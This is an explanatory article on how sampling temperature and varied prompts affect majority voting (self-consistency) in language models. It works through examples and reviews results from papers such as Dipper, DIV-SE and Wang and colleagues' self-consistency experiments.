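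Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities of individual tokens, which can change the most likely answer. Suppose a model can begin a solution in four ways. One opening leads to a wrong answer, and the model chooses it with probability 0.4 at a temperature of 1. The other three lead to the correct answer, and the model chooses each with probability 0.2.

| Temperature | Wrong answer | Correct answer |
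|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 43% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 32% | 68% |

Below a temperature of about 0.63, the most probable opening is more likely than the other three combined, so a vote over many samples returns the wrong answer. If several openings led to the wrong answer instead, raising the temperature would make that answer more likely. In a real response, a higher temperature would also make every later token more random, causing more errors.

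In *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that raising the temperature on mathematics problems made single responses less accurate but made votes more accurate when there were enough samples for the vote to settle. The accuracy of these settled votes often peaked near a temperature of 1. A settled vote returns the model's most common answer, so the temperature must have changed that answer on some questions. Votes needed more samples to settle at higher temperatures, so the best temperature was lower when there were fewer samples.

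The choice of temperature can matter for a small model. With 40 votes on the MATH benchmark, Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 36.5% accuracy over ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0 and reached 40.8% at the best one. Li and colleagues also designed a method that lowers the temperature during sampling when the top two answers are close and raises it when one is well ahead. This increased the average to 38.7% but the best result only to 41.0%, so the method mainly protects against a poor initial temperature.

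Raising the temperature reduces single-response accuracy by varying amounts. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, found that Qwen3-4B's average accuracy hardly changed between temperatures of 0 and 1.2, but that the model solved different hard questions at different temperatures. Across four small Qwen3 models, sampling at many temperatures raised coverage by an average of 7.3 points over sampling at one. This took about twelve times as many samples, but in one test, adding that many at a single temperature solved no further problems once the researchers had excluded lucky guesses.

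Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, compared mixed and single temperatures with equal numbers of samples. The best mixture beat any one fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some sample sizes. Most of this advantage disappeared when they chose the single temperature to suit the number of samples. Both papers measured coverage, and a vote may gain nothing from the same samples. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, only 2 of 1,024 attempts at a temperature of 0.7 were correct, far too few to win a vote.

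A higher temperature does not fully reverse the effects of reinforcement learning either. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, raised a trained model's temperature until its outputs had the same entropy as the base model's. The trained model's coverage improved slightly but remained below the base model's.

Samples can also vary substantially and still miss the same errors. *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026) had a model look for errors in 100 data tables. At a temperature of 0.7, its samples flagged noticeably different sets of cells but missed the same errors as at a temperature of 0. Voting produced a lower detection score than the average individual sample on 62 of the tables, and voting did no better on tables where the samples differed most.

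## How can varying the prompt change the outcome of a vote?

When samples come from several prompts, the vote converges to the answer with the highest average probability across those prompts, which may not be the most likely answer under any one of them. Varying the prompt can therefore correct the vote on a question that repeated sampling from one prompt would always get wrong, but it can also introduce an error on a question that one good prompt would get right.

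### A vote over several distributions

Suppose a program draws a share λᵢ of its samples with prompt wᵢ. As the samples accumulate, each answer's share of the votes approaches the weighted average of its probabilities, so the vote settles on

arg maxₐ Σᵢ λᵢ p(a | q, wᵢ)

Komiyama and colleagues derive this formula for a mixture of different models, but the same mathematics applies to one model with different prompts. The limit is the same whether the program picks a prompt at random for each sample or uses each prompt a fixed number of times.

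The modal ceiling that Bay and Yearick describe now depends on the averaged distribution, so a different set of prompts can raise it.

Picking a prompt at random for a single response gives an expected accuracy no higher than always using the most accurate prompt, because it is the weighted average of the prompts' accuracies. Komiyama and colleagues prove the same result for picking among models, and point out that it no longer holds when responses are combined by a vote.

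### Three mixtures

The correct answer to the bakery question is 9. Suppose each of three prompts makes the model prone to a different mistake.

| Answer | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (correct) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 18 | 0.45 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.20 |
| 33 | 0.075 | 0.45 | 0.075 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

Under each prompt, a wrong answer is slightly more probable than 9, so a large vote using any single prompt fails. If the samples are split equally among the prompts, 9 keeps its probability of 0.40 while each wrong answer falls to 0.20, and a large vote succeeds. An unequal split also works as long as no prompt supplies more than about 87% of the samples.

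The program has to pool all the samples before it counts them. If it first took a separate vote for each of the three prompts, the winners would be 18, 33 and 8, and a second vote among them could not produce the correct answer.

Now suppose that all three prompts give 18 a probability of 0.45 and 9 a probability of 0.40. Averaging leaves these probabilities unchanged. No choice of shares could help, because an answer that beats the correct one under every prompt also beats it in every weighted average. Likewise, a correct answer that is the most likely under every prompt remains the most likely in any mixture of them.

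In the third case, one prompt is good and two are poor. The good prompt gives the correct answer a probability of 0.50 and one wrong answer 0.30. The poor prompts give the correct answer 0.30 and the same wrong answer 0.60. Averaged over the three prompts, the correct answer has 0.37 and the wrong one 0.50, so the mixture favors the wrong answer, although the good prompt alone would have favored the correct one. More than 60% of the samples would have to come from the good prompt to reverse this. Wang and colleagues saw the same problem in 2022 when they let models of different sizes vote together and the weaker models made the result worse.

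The next table shows how often the vote is correct in each case, with equal numbers of samples from each prompt and ties broken at random. We assume that the remaining probability in the third case is split between two other wrong answers.

| | 1 response | 3 votes | 99 votes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different mistakes, one prompt | 40% | 41% | 29% | 0% |
| Different mistakes, three prompts | 40% | 47% | 99% | 100% |
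| Same mistake, three prompts | 40% | 41% | 29% | 0% |
| Good prompt alone | 50% | 57% | 99% | 100% |
| Good prompt with two poor ones | 37% | 35% | 7% | 0% |

With three votes, the mixture of prompts that make different mistakes is only six points better than a single prompt. The advantage becomes large when there are enough votes to show which answer leads. The damage from the poor prompts also grows with the number of votes.

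A useful set of prompts must make the model's errors differ from one prompt to another without losing much accuracy. Rewording a prompt doesn't help if the same wrong answer still gets the most votes, and prompts that make a shared mistake more likely are worse than no variation.

### How much do prompts change a model's answers?

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how prompting strategies affect large votes in *Rethinking the Role of Prompting Strategies in LLM Test-Time Scaling*. They call a question "hard" for a prompt if some wrong answer is more probable than the correct one. The table gives the share of hard questions for five of their strategies across six mathematics and science benchmarks.

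| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 11.6% | 28.2% |
| Split the question into sub-questions | 12.3% | 28.1% |
| State the relevant principles first | 12.8% | 31.3% |
| No instruction | 13.4% | 29.3% |
| Recall similar problems first | 18.4% | 31.1% |

These totals do not show whether the same questions were hard under every prompt, which decides between the first case and the second. Another experiment by Liu and colleagues, on GSM8K, gives some indication. They used their knowledge of the results to pick the best strategy for each question. One response from Qwen2.5-7B under that strategy was more accurate than a vote among any number of responses under a single strategy used for all questions, so different strategies suited different questions. But accuracy did not rise further with more samples, because some questions were hard under every strategy.

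In practice, the best prompt for a question is not known in advance. When Liu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B to choose a prompt for each question, it picked step-by-step reasoning for 99.7% of them, and its accuracy hardly changed. A prompt ensemble avoids this choice by using all the prompts, but it also counts the votes from the unsuitable ones.

A prompt's usefulness in a vote depends on how it spreads its errors across wrong answers as well as on its accuracy. On one GSM8K question, the prompt that asked for principles first gave the correct answer with probability 0.64 and two wrong answers with probabilities 0.35 and 0.01. The step-by-step prompt gave the correct answer with probability 0.60 and split its errors evenly between two wrong answers, at 0.20 each.

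| Votes | Principles first | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 70.9% | 69.6% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 76.9% |

Liu and colleagues found that simple step-by-step prompting usually had the most evenly spread errors. They suspect that elaborate instructions restrict how the model reasons and so concentrate its mistakes. If they are right, an ensemble of highly specific prompts starts at a disadvantage, because each member may repeat its own mistake more often than a plain prompt would.

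Research disagrees about how strongly models react to their prompts. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that they react strongly. In one study, formats with the same meaning differed by up to 76 percentage points in accuracy, and in another, the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat were 45 points apart. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of this sensitivity to the scoring. It tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks, and the differences shrank substantially when a language model judged the answers instead of a program that required an exact match. When a scoring program fails to recognize an answer, the ensemble loses a vote, but its members' errors don't become less alike.

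The effect of a prompt may also be weaker in the models that people now use. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 50 open models and found that larger models and models with supervised fine-tuning were less sensitive to small changes in a prompt. Worked examples in the prompt also reduced sensitivity. Qin and colleagues measured changes in how the words of the input jointly affect the output. These changes could be severe even when the output stayed the same, in which case they would not affect a vote.

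Changing the worked examples in the prompt can have a moderate effect on a vote's accuracy. Wang and colleagues wrote three sets of examples by hand for PaLM-540B, and its voting accuracy on GSM8K was 74.4%, 72.1% and 70.4%. Voting raised accuracy by 16 to 18 points with each set.

### How Dipper chooses its prompts

Hu and colleagues propose Dipper, a method for finding prompts that are both accurate and different from one another, as an alternative to repeated sampling. A language model writes many candidate prompts, a selection procedure picks a few of them, and a program combines the responses to those few, usually by a plurality vote.

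Hu and colleagues developed the candidates from seven short instructions based on earlier research. One tells the model to think step by step, another to rephrase the question before responding, and a third to "answer this question as a scientist would". They gave all seven to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked for 200 similar but diverse instructions. The new instructions include using analogies, considering the opposite, and thinking like a lawyer building a case. GPT-4o received no description of the task, so the instructions are general. One is to use mathematical logic even on non-mathematical questions, an instruction that is unlikely to change much on a mathematics test.

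Qwen2-Math-1.5B's accuracy with these prompts ranged from about 46% to 56% on a sample of questions from MATH. Most of the prompts led to higher accuracy than no instruction. This range suggests that few of the candidates would do serious harm, which matters for the third case above.

Choosing five prompts from 200 allows about 2.5 billion combinations, far too many to test. Dipper instead gives each set of prompts a score that is cheap to compute:

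score = log det(RRᵀ) + α × Σᵢ uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the accuracy of prompt i on a small set of validation questions, and α sets how much accuracy counts relative to variety. Each row of the matrix R is a vector of length 1 that represents the meaning of one prompt. A separate sentence-embedding model produces these vectors, and prompts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.

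Two prompts are enough to show what the determinant measures. The entries of RRᵀ are the similarities between prompts, which equal 1 for a prompt and itself. If the two prompts have a similarity of c, then

det(RRᵀ) = 1 − c²

The two vectors form the sides of a parallelogram, and 1 − c² is the square of its area. Perpendicular vectors form a square with an area of 1. As the vectors turn toward each other, the parallelogram gets thinner, and its area reaches zero when they coincide. With three prompts, the determinant is the squared volume of a slanted box, and with more prompts it is the equivalent of that squared volume in more dimensions. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) uses the same measure to reward a model for varied responses.

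Suppose Dipper has already chosen a prompt with an accuracy of 0.60 and must choose a second from two candidates. Candidate X has an accuracy of 0.60 and a similarity of 0.8 to the first prompt. Candidate Y is less accurate, at 0.50, but its similarity to the first prompt is only 0.4.

| | Determinant | Its logarithm | Score with α = 2 | Score with α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate X | 0.36 | −1.02 | 1.38 | 10.98 |
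| Candidate Y | 0.84 | −0.17 | 2.03 | 10.83 |

Dipper picks the less accurate but more distinctive prompt when α = 2, and the more accurate one when α = 10. The choice switches at an α of about 8.5.

The greedy search starts with the prompt that was most accurate on the validation questions, then repeatedly adds whichever prompt gives the enlarged set the highest score. Picking five prompts this way takes fewer than 800 score calculations, and the language model has to answer the validation questions only once with each of the 200 prompts. Hu and colleagues justify the greedy search with a classical guarantee that it comes close to the best possible set. Its standard form requires that adding an item never lowers the score, but adding a vector of length 1 never raises the determinant and usually lowers it. The guarantee therefore doesn't directly apply, although a greedy search may still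 work well in practice.

Dipper's score also prevents it from ever using the same prompt twice, even where repeating one good prompt would be best, because identical prompts have a determinant of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. The score measures how different the instructions are but contains no information about the model's mistakes. Two instructions can differ greatly in meaning and still lead to the same wrong answer.

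### Seven prompts against one

Hu and colleagues began with the seven original instructions, before any selection. They drew 500 questions from MATH, reserved 20 for validation and tested on the other 480. Every ensemble had seven members, and every prompt included the same four worked examples, so only the added instruction varied.

| Seven responses from Qwen2-Math-1.5B | Accuracy of the vote |
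|---|---|
| No added instruction | 55.76% |
| One instruction used seven times, averaged over the seven instructions | 56.55% |
| Seven different instructions | 57.31% |

Using seven different instructions was 1.55 points better than ordinary repeated sampling. About half of this gain, 0.79 points, came from adding any of these instructions, even the same one every time. The other 0.76 points came from using different ones.

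The part that comes from variety is small, between three and four questions out of 480. For comparison, if two equally good methods differed in correctness on a tenth of the questions, or 48, in a single run, one would typically finish about seven questions ahead by chance. Repeating the experiment reduces the uncertainty from random sampling, but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

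The middle row is also an average, so at least one instruction must have scored 56.55% or higher, and a researcher who knew the best one might have matched the varied ensemble by repeating it. Hu and colleagues recognize this and recommend variety particularly when nobody knows in advance which prompt will perform best. Spreading the votes over seven prompts then reduces the risk of relying on a poor one.

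They also tested every combination of one to seven instructions, with seven responses in each ensemble. As the number of instructions rose, accuracy generally increased and varied less between combinations. The variation fell partly because the largest combinations are few and overlap heavily. There are 35 ways to choose three instructions from seven, but only seven ways to choose six and one way to choose all seven. Any two of the sets of six share five instructions.

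### Results with selected prompts

Dipper, using nine prompts selected from the 200 candidates, raised the accuracy of Qwen2-Math-1.5B by close to 10 points over a single response. Hu and colleagues give this as a relative gain of about 20%, which implies that a single response was right about half the time. Seven repeated samples with no added instruction already reached 55.76%, so voting alone accounts for more than half of the improvement.

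Three selected prompts were enough to make the small model slightly more accurate than Qwen2-Math-7B, which has nearly five times as many parameters. Hu and colleagues describe Dipper's advantage over repeated sampling as about equal to the larger model's advantage over the smaller one.

This table gives their results for two newer models in more detail. "Most accurate prompts" means the prompts that scored highest on the validation questions, with no attempt to make them different from one another. Each question is worth about 0.2 points.

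| Model and number of members | Repeated sampling | Most accurate prompts | Dipper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, 3 | 42.18% | 42.98% | 42.98% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 5 | 44.33% | 44.65% | 44.86% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 7 | 45.12% | 45.91% | 46.54% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 9 | 45.43% | 47.80% | 49.26% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 3 | 47.38% | 51.36% | 51.57% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 5 | 49.54% | 53.25% | 52.62% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 7 | 51.07% | 53.04% | 53.25% |
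| Qwen3-1.7B, 9 | 51.70% | 53.04% | 54.51% |

Dipper beat repeated sampling in all eight rows, by 0.5 to 4.2 points. The largest gaps, of 15 to 20 questions, are hard to attribute to chance. The rows are not independent, though, because the greedy search builds each larger set by adding to the smaller one.

The evidence for selecting prompts by their variety is weaker. Dipper did better than taking the most accurate prompts in six of eight comparisons, tied in one and did worse in one. In three of the six wins, the margin was a single question. Dipper was clearly ahead only with nine members, by about seven questions for each model. This pattern may be real, since a list of the most accurate prompts probably contains more near-duplicates as it gets longer.

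The gains were smaller on GSM8K, where Qwen2-Math-1.5B is already right more than 80% of the time, and they varied widely outside mathematics. Hu and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on three language tasks, using candidate instructions that a model had inferred from five examples of each task. The table shows accuracy with nine members.

| | Repeated sampling | Most accurate prompts | Dipper |
|---|---|---|---|
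| Finding synonyms | 4.9% | 17.5% | 18.8% |
| Unscrambling words | 17.4% | 25.3% | 33.3% |
| Sorting words | 46.0% | 33.8% | 50.0% |

On synonyms, better instructions produced nearly all the improvement. Word sorting is the best example of variety helping, because the most accurate prompts did much worse than repeated sampling while Dipper did better than repeated sampling. With only three members, however, Dipper scored 38.8% on word sorting and repeated sampling scored 42.1%.

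Dipper can also be combined with other methods. When five members reviewed their own responses before the vote, accuracy on MATH rose from 57% to 65%. This gain was much larger than the one from varied instructions, but the reviews required extra calls to the model. Hu and colleagues also replaced the vote with a scoring model.

### Does the selection score predict accuracy?

To check the score, Hu and colleagues computed it for many sets of prompts and compared it with each set's accuracy on the test questions. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. On MATH, the correlation reached about 0.8 at the best value of α. On GSM8K, it ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45, depending on α.

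The score's predictive power on MATH seems to come mostly from combining variety with accuracy. In the first version of the paper, the correlation was 0.18 when α was zero, so the score measured variety alone. The correlation rose as accuracy received more weight, and in the published version it fell again once α was too large. This supports the idea that a good set of prompts needs both. But 0.8 is the best of several values of α, and someone applying Dipper to a new task would have to choose α without seeing the test results.

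Another experiment restricted the candidates to a group of prompts with similar meanings. Sets of five from this group were less varied and much less accurate than sets from the full 200. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that a diverse pool matters, but the prompts in that group may also have been worse individually, which would explain part of the loss.

### Twenty validation questions

The accuracy term in the score is based on only 20 questions, so each uᵢ changes in steps of 5 percentage points. If all 200 prompts had a true accuracy of 50%, about four of them would score at least 15 out of 20 by luck. The real spread would be somewhat smaller, because some questions are easy or hard under every prompt. Even so, 20 questions are too few to reliably rank prompts whose true accuracies mostly lie within 10 percentage points of one another.

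Noise in the validation scores can outweigh the variety that Dipper is designed to find. Hu and colleagues compare five instructions that describe different approaches with five paraphrases of "let's think step by step". The logarithm of the determinant, which measures variety, is −1.24 for the first set and −1.80 for the second. With α = 2, the paraphrases would make up this difference of 0.56 if each were 5.6 percentage points more accurate, which is about one more correct validation answer per prompt.

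*Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) shows how badly selecting an ensemble on a small dataset can mislead. The study gave models different personas and searched exhaustively for the eight-member ensemble that scored best on its development data. That ensemble scored 82.0% on the development data but only about 70% on unseen data, almost the same as a simple vote without the search. Dipper should be less prone to this because half of its score depends only on the wording of the prompts and so cannot overfit the validation answers.

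Hu and colleagues allowed Qwen2-Math-1.5B at most 512 tokens per response. This adds to the uncertainty, because an instruction that made the model write more briefly could have improved accuracy simply by letting it finish its responses. If the same limit applied to the Qwen3 models, it would have mattered more, because larger models of that family wrote much longer responses in Althoubi's experiments, even with thinking turned off.

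### Fewer distinct answers

In the first version of the paper, Hu and colleagues reported that ensembles using more of their seven instructions were more accurate but gave fewer distinct answers, which they described as greater consistency. If varied prompts spread a model's errors, an ensemble with more prompts should instead contain more distinct answers.

Mixing prompts cannot by itself reduce the expected number of distinct answers below the average for single-prompt ensembles. For any answer, let xᵢ be the probability that a response under prompt i does not give it. The probability that seven responses all miss the answer is x₁ × x₂ × … × x₇ under seven different prompts and xᵢ⁷ under prompt i alone. By the inequality between geometric and arithmetic means, the product is never larger than the average of the seven values xᵢ⁷. Every answer is therefore at least as likely to appear in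 the mixed ensemble as in the single-prompt ensembles on average, so the expected number of distinct answers is at least as high. In the bakery example with different mistakes, three responses contain an average of 2.03 distinct answers under one prompt and 2.37 under three.

The decline must then come from chance or from how the researchers filled up the smaller combinations. It was also tiny, with averages for all the combinations between about 2.94 and 3.00 distinct answers per question. The decline is therefore not good evidence against varied prompts, but the result does not support them either, because the number of distinct answers should have risen visibly if the errors had become much more different from each other.

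Counting distinct answers is an indirect test. The mechanism depends on whether a wrong answer that wins the vote under one prompt also wins under the others, and neither the number of distinct answers nor the distance between instructions measures this. The seven-prompt experiment comes closest because it compares varied instructions with the same instructions repeated. The experiments with selected prompts do not compare their results with nine responses from the best single prompt. Two other papers include this kind of comparison. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that twelve varied prompts beat the best prompt repeated twelve times at checking proofs, whereas *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) found that varied strategies did not help on competition mathematics.

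## Do varied prompts beat repeated sampling in direct tests?

Varied prompts have clearly beaten repeated sampling in some experiments and made no measurable difference in others. A fair test gives both methods the same number of responses and samples them in the same way. It also separates the effect of variety from the quality of the prompts, because a set of new prompts can win by containing better ones. Most experiments, including the earliest, fail at least one of these conditions.

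### Shuffled examples and greedy decoding

When Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency in 2022, they compared it with two prompt ensembles on LaMDA-137B, a now-obsolete Google model. One ensemble gave the model the same worked examples in 40 random orders. The other used three sets of examples that the researchers wrote by hand. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, on SVAMP (another set of arithmetic word problems) and on the harder part of the ARC question set.

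| LaMDA-137B | Responses | GSM8K | SVAMP | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy response | 1 | 17.1% | 38.9% | 55.1% |
| Three sets of examples | 3 | 18.6% | 42.1% | 57.0% |
| 40 orders of the same examples | 40 | 19.2% | 42.7% | 57.0% |
| Self-consistency | 40 | 27.7% | 53.3% | 59.8% |

Varied prompts lost by a wide margin, but the comparison changed both the prompts and the decoding method. Both prompt ensembles took a single greedy response from each prompt, while self-consistency sampled its responses. The ensemble with three sets of examples also had far fewer votes. On GSM8K, forty greedy votes gained only 2.1 points over one, which suggests that reordering the examples seldom changed which answer won.

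In *Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language Models*, six of the same researchers soon separated the two changes by testing prompt ensembles with and without sampling, always with 40 responses (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022). They shuffled the worked examples in one ensemble, and in the other they replaced the written reasoning (the "rationale") in one example per prompt with reasoning the model had generated.

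The table shows PaLM-540B's results on five tasks. In ANLI, the model judges whether one statement follows from another; in QQP, whether two questions mean the same thing; and in WiC, whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenBookQA contains science questions.

| PaLM-540B | GSM8K | ANLI (first part) | OpenBookQA | QQP | WiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy response | 56.5% | 68.8% | 86.4% | 75.6% | 65.2% |
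| Shuffled examples, greedy | 59.6% | 72.0% | 87.6% | 76.6% | 62.1% |
| Shuffled examples, sampled | 75.4% | 78.7% | 91.0% | 80.9% | 62.5% |
| New rationales, greedy | 58.9% | 70.1% | 87.4% | 76.6% | 66.5% |
| New rationales, sampled | 73.8% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 81.2% | 65.2% |
| Self-consistency | 74.4% | 78.5% | 90.0% | 78.9% | 66.9% |

On GSM8K, sampling raised the scores of both prompt ensembles by about 15 points, to within a point of self-consistency. Greedy decoding had caused nearly all of the earlier gap, and varying the prompts added little once the responses were sampled. Wang and colleagues concluded that sampling the model's reasoning matters more than how the prompt varies.

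The two papers differ on which prompt ensemble scored 75.4% on GSM8K and which scored 73.8%. The original paper reports the higher score for different sets of examples and the lower one for shuffled orders, so one paper probably has the labels swapped. The conclusion is the same either way, since both scores are within a point of 74.4%.

These prompts were also very similar to one another, because shuffling keeps every example and replacing one rationale leaves the others unchanged. On WiC, Wang and colleagues tried replacing every rationale in each prompt. When they combined this with sampling, PaLM-540B's accuracy rose to 70.8%, compared with 66.9% for self-consistency. GPT-3 gained much more, rising from 55.6% to 67.6%.

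GPT-3 gained 12 points with the same number of responses, but the gain may not come from variety. Its single greedy response was right 55.5% of the time with the hand-written rationales and 65.5% with no rationales. The hand-written rationales apparently made the model worse, so any method that removed them would have helped. Greedy decoding with all the rationales replaced did about as well as sampling (68.0%), which also suggests that the prompts had improved.

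### Different worked examples

Drawing new worked examples changes the prompt more than shuffling does. Li, Lin and colleagues (2022) did this in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*. For each question, their method, DiVeRSe, picks five random sets of worked examples and samples 20 responses with each set. The baseline samples 100 responses with one set. DiVeRSe's best-known results also use a trained verifier, but Li and colleagues separately compared the two ways of sampling under a plain vote.

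The next table shows that comparison for three OpenAI models of the time. CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test, and the questions in CLUTRR are about how characters in a short story are related.

| | GSM8K, one set | GSM8K, five sets | CommonsenseQA, one set | CommonsenseQA, five sets | CLUTRR, one set | CLUTRR, five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 18.9% | 21.3% | 57.4% | 57.5% | 42.5% | 45.9% |
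| text-davinci-002 | 58.2% | 61.3% | 72.9% | 77.3% | 34.9% | 35.6% |
| code-davinci-002 | 76.7% | 80.0% | 77.3% | 78.8% | 35.6% | 43.8% |

Five sets did better in all nine comparisons, by an average of 3 points. One of the nine is doubtful, because elsewhere the paper gives code-davinci-002's score on CommonsenseQA with five sets as 75.4%, below the baseline. The GSM8K gains are harder to dismiss, because the test has 1,319 questions and a gain of 3.3 points is about 43 more correct answers.

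This comparison is fairer than the greedy ones, but it still doesn't isolate the effect of variety. Li and colleagues do not specify which examples the baseline used, and the choice matters. With PaLM-540B, switching between hand-written sets had changed the vote's accuracy on the same test by up to 4 points. If the baseline's one set was below average, five random sets would have beaten it even if variety made no difference. Averaging the baseline over many random sets would have ruled this out.

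Li and colleagues also divided the 100 responses in other ways. With code-davinci-002 on GSM8K, the results were:

| Sets of examples | Responses per set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 76.7% |
| 5 | 20 | 80.0% |
| 10 | 10 | 79.8% |
| 100 | 1 | 73.0% |

The fall at 100 sets is odd. If every response were sampled in the same way, using 100 random sets instead of ten would only bring the vote closer to the average over all possible sets, and going from five sets to ten had changed almost nothing. Li and colleagues may have used the greedy response for each prompt in the last row, since they describe it as using only diverse prompts, as opposed to sampling. If so, the result repeats what happened with LaMDA and PaLM.

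They also counted the distinct final answers among the responses to each question and found more with varied prompts. Unlike the tiny decline that Hu and colleagues reported, this suggests that different prompts led the model to different mistakes, though not necessarily ones that affected which answer won the vote.

### Different approaches to the problem

In *Diversity of Thought Improves Reasoning Abilities of LLMs* (2023), Naik, Chandrasekaran and colleagues argue that the prompts should differ in how they tell the model to solve a problem. For their method, DIV-SE, they first ask a language model to name suitable approaches, such as working backwards or using algebra. They repeat this request 100 times with random questions from the task and keep the approaches named most often. They then pair these approaches with personas, such as Alan Turing, and test each pair on fewer than 20 validation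 questions. The most accurate pairs form the ensemble.

DIV-SE's largest gain was on Blocksworld, a planning task in which the model must list the moves that rearrange stacks of blocks. On 500 problems with four or five blocks, DIV-SE raised GPT-4's accuracy by 29.6 percentage points. The baseline was a single response, so this gain combines the effects of better prompts, varied prompts and voting.

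| GPT-4, Blocksworld with 4 or 5 blocks | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One response, standard prompt | 40.0% |
| Three samples, standard prompt | 38.2% |
| Ten samples, standard prompt | 41.2% |
| One response, finite state machine approach | 55.8% |
| One response, Turing persona explaining each action | 57.8% |
| One response, Turing persona placing blocks progressively | 58.8% |
| DIV-SE | 69.6% |

DIV-SE beat ten samples from the standard prompt by 28.4 points with far fewer calls. It beat the standard prompt without repeated sampling by 29.6 points, but the best new prompt alone accounted for 18.8 of those points, nearly two thirds. Combining the prompts added the other 10.8. Naik and colleagues did not test repeated sampling from the best new prompt, so some of those 10.8 points could have come from voting alone.

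Variety probably did contribute. The three new prompts in the table have an average accuracy of 57.5%. Assuming they made up the ensemble and failed independently across the problems, a vote would be right about 61% of the time if wrong plans always matched, and about 72% if they never matched and ties were broken at random. The actual 69.6% is close to the upper figure, so the prompts must have failed on substantially different problems. The ensemble's size is slightly uncertain, because the experimental setup gives three members for planning tasks but a comment on the failures in the easier three-block version mentions five.

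The gains over repeated sampling were smaller on other tasks. The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, and on CommonsenseQA when each method used the same number of calls.

| GPT-3.5 | Calls | One response | Repeated sampling | DIV-SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 5 | 59.0% | 63.4% | 72.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 3 | 71.4% | 72.0% | 74.5% |

On AQuA, the individual prompts again beat the standard one. With worked examples in the prompts, the standard prompt scored 57.5%, the best new prompt listed in the paper scored 65.7%, and the ensemble scored 72.8%. Naik and colleagues reused the AQuA approaches on counting and probability problems from MATH, where DIV-SE scored 44.9% and five repeated samples scored 38.2%. This result makes it less likely that the approaches merely suited the few validation questions.

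DIV-SE used greedy decoding for every member, as the failed prompt ensembles of 2022 had. Shuffling the examples in a prompt mostly left the greedy response unchanged or changed it without improving it, but prompting with a new approach could change it enough to correct errors. An even larger gain came on a graph-coloring task, but an external checker picked that ensemble's answer, so the gain is not evidence about voting.

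### Words and programs

Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples*, tested a bigger change of approach with a better control. They had a model make 40 attempts, half in words and half by writing programs that a computer ran. The worked examples for both methods used the same questions. After the first attempt with each method, they sampled at a temperature of 0.7.

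Models tend to make different errors when they solve a problem in words than when they write a program to solve it. A worded solution may contain an arithmetic slip such as 53 − 35 = 8, whereas the computer running a program does the arithmetic correctly, but the model may have used division where it needed a remainder. Across five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and five sets of 500 questions, voting over a mixture of worded solutions and programs was more accurate overall than voting over 40 worded solutions or 40 programs.

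The mixture did better than either method alone, as one would expect if their errors differ. If it had gained only because computers are better at arithmetic, 40 programs should have done at least as well. But this ensemble used a computer, so the result may not carry over to two differently worded instructions.

Saparkhan and colleagues also stopped early when the two approaches agreed. On average, 78.6% of questions needed only one worded attempt and one program. For each model, at least 99% of the answers that both approaches gave were "safe", meaning that the answer was correct or the full vote would also have been wrong. Agreement therefore shows that further votes are unlikely to help, but the answer may still be wrong.

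Some recent systems vary the whole procedure. In *PoTRE*, Kankariya and Arık (2026) combined four ways of using Gemini 3 Flash: a debate between a proposer and a critic, a team that plans and checks its work, a search over many samples, and a single chain of reasoning. This mixture did better than larger ensembles of identical members, which they describe as prone to "groupthink", while using a similar number of tokens or fewer. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, the search was less accurate on average but solved 14% of the tasks that the other three missed. However, removing some of the procedures to suit a task could also raise accuracy while cutting the number of tokens by up to 85%. Because the system also includes debate, checking and a final step that reconciles the answers, its results do not isolate the effect of varied prompts.

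### Judging mathematical proofs

The best direct evidence for varied prompts comes from a different kind of task, checking mathematical proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (April 2026) had language models judge whether proofs of olympiad-level problems were correct, and compared their verdicts with those of human experts. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the rate at which a model accepts correct proofs and the rate at which it rejects flawed ones.

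The prompt had a large effect on this task. One strict prompt, which asked for a step-by-step evaluation, lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points because the model rejected too many correct proofs. Smaller models given more lenient prompts often accepted incorrect proofs. They sometimes repeated a proof's faulty reasoning, or filled in a missing argument themselves without counting the gap as a mistake.

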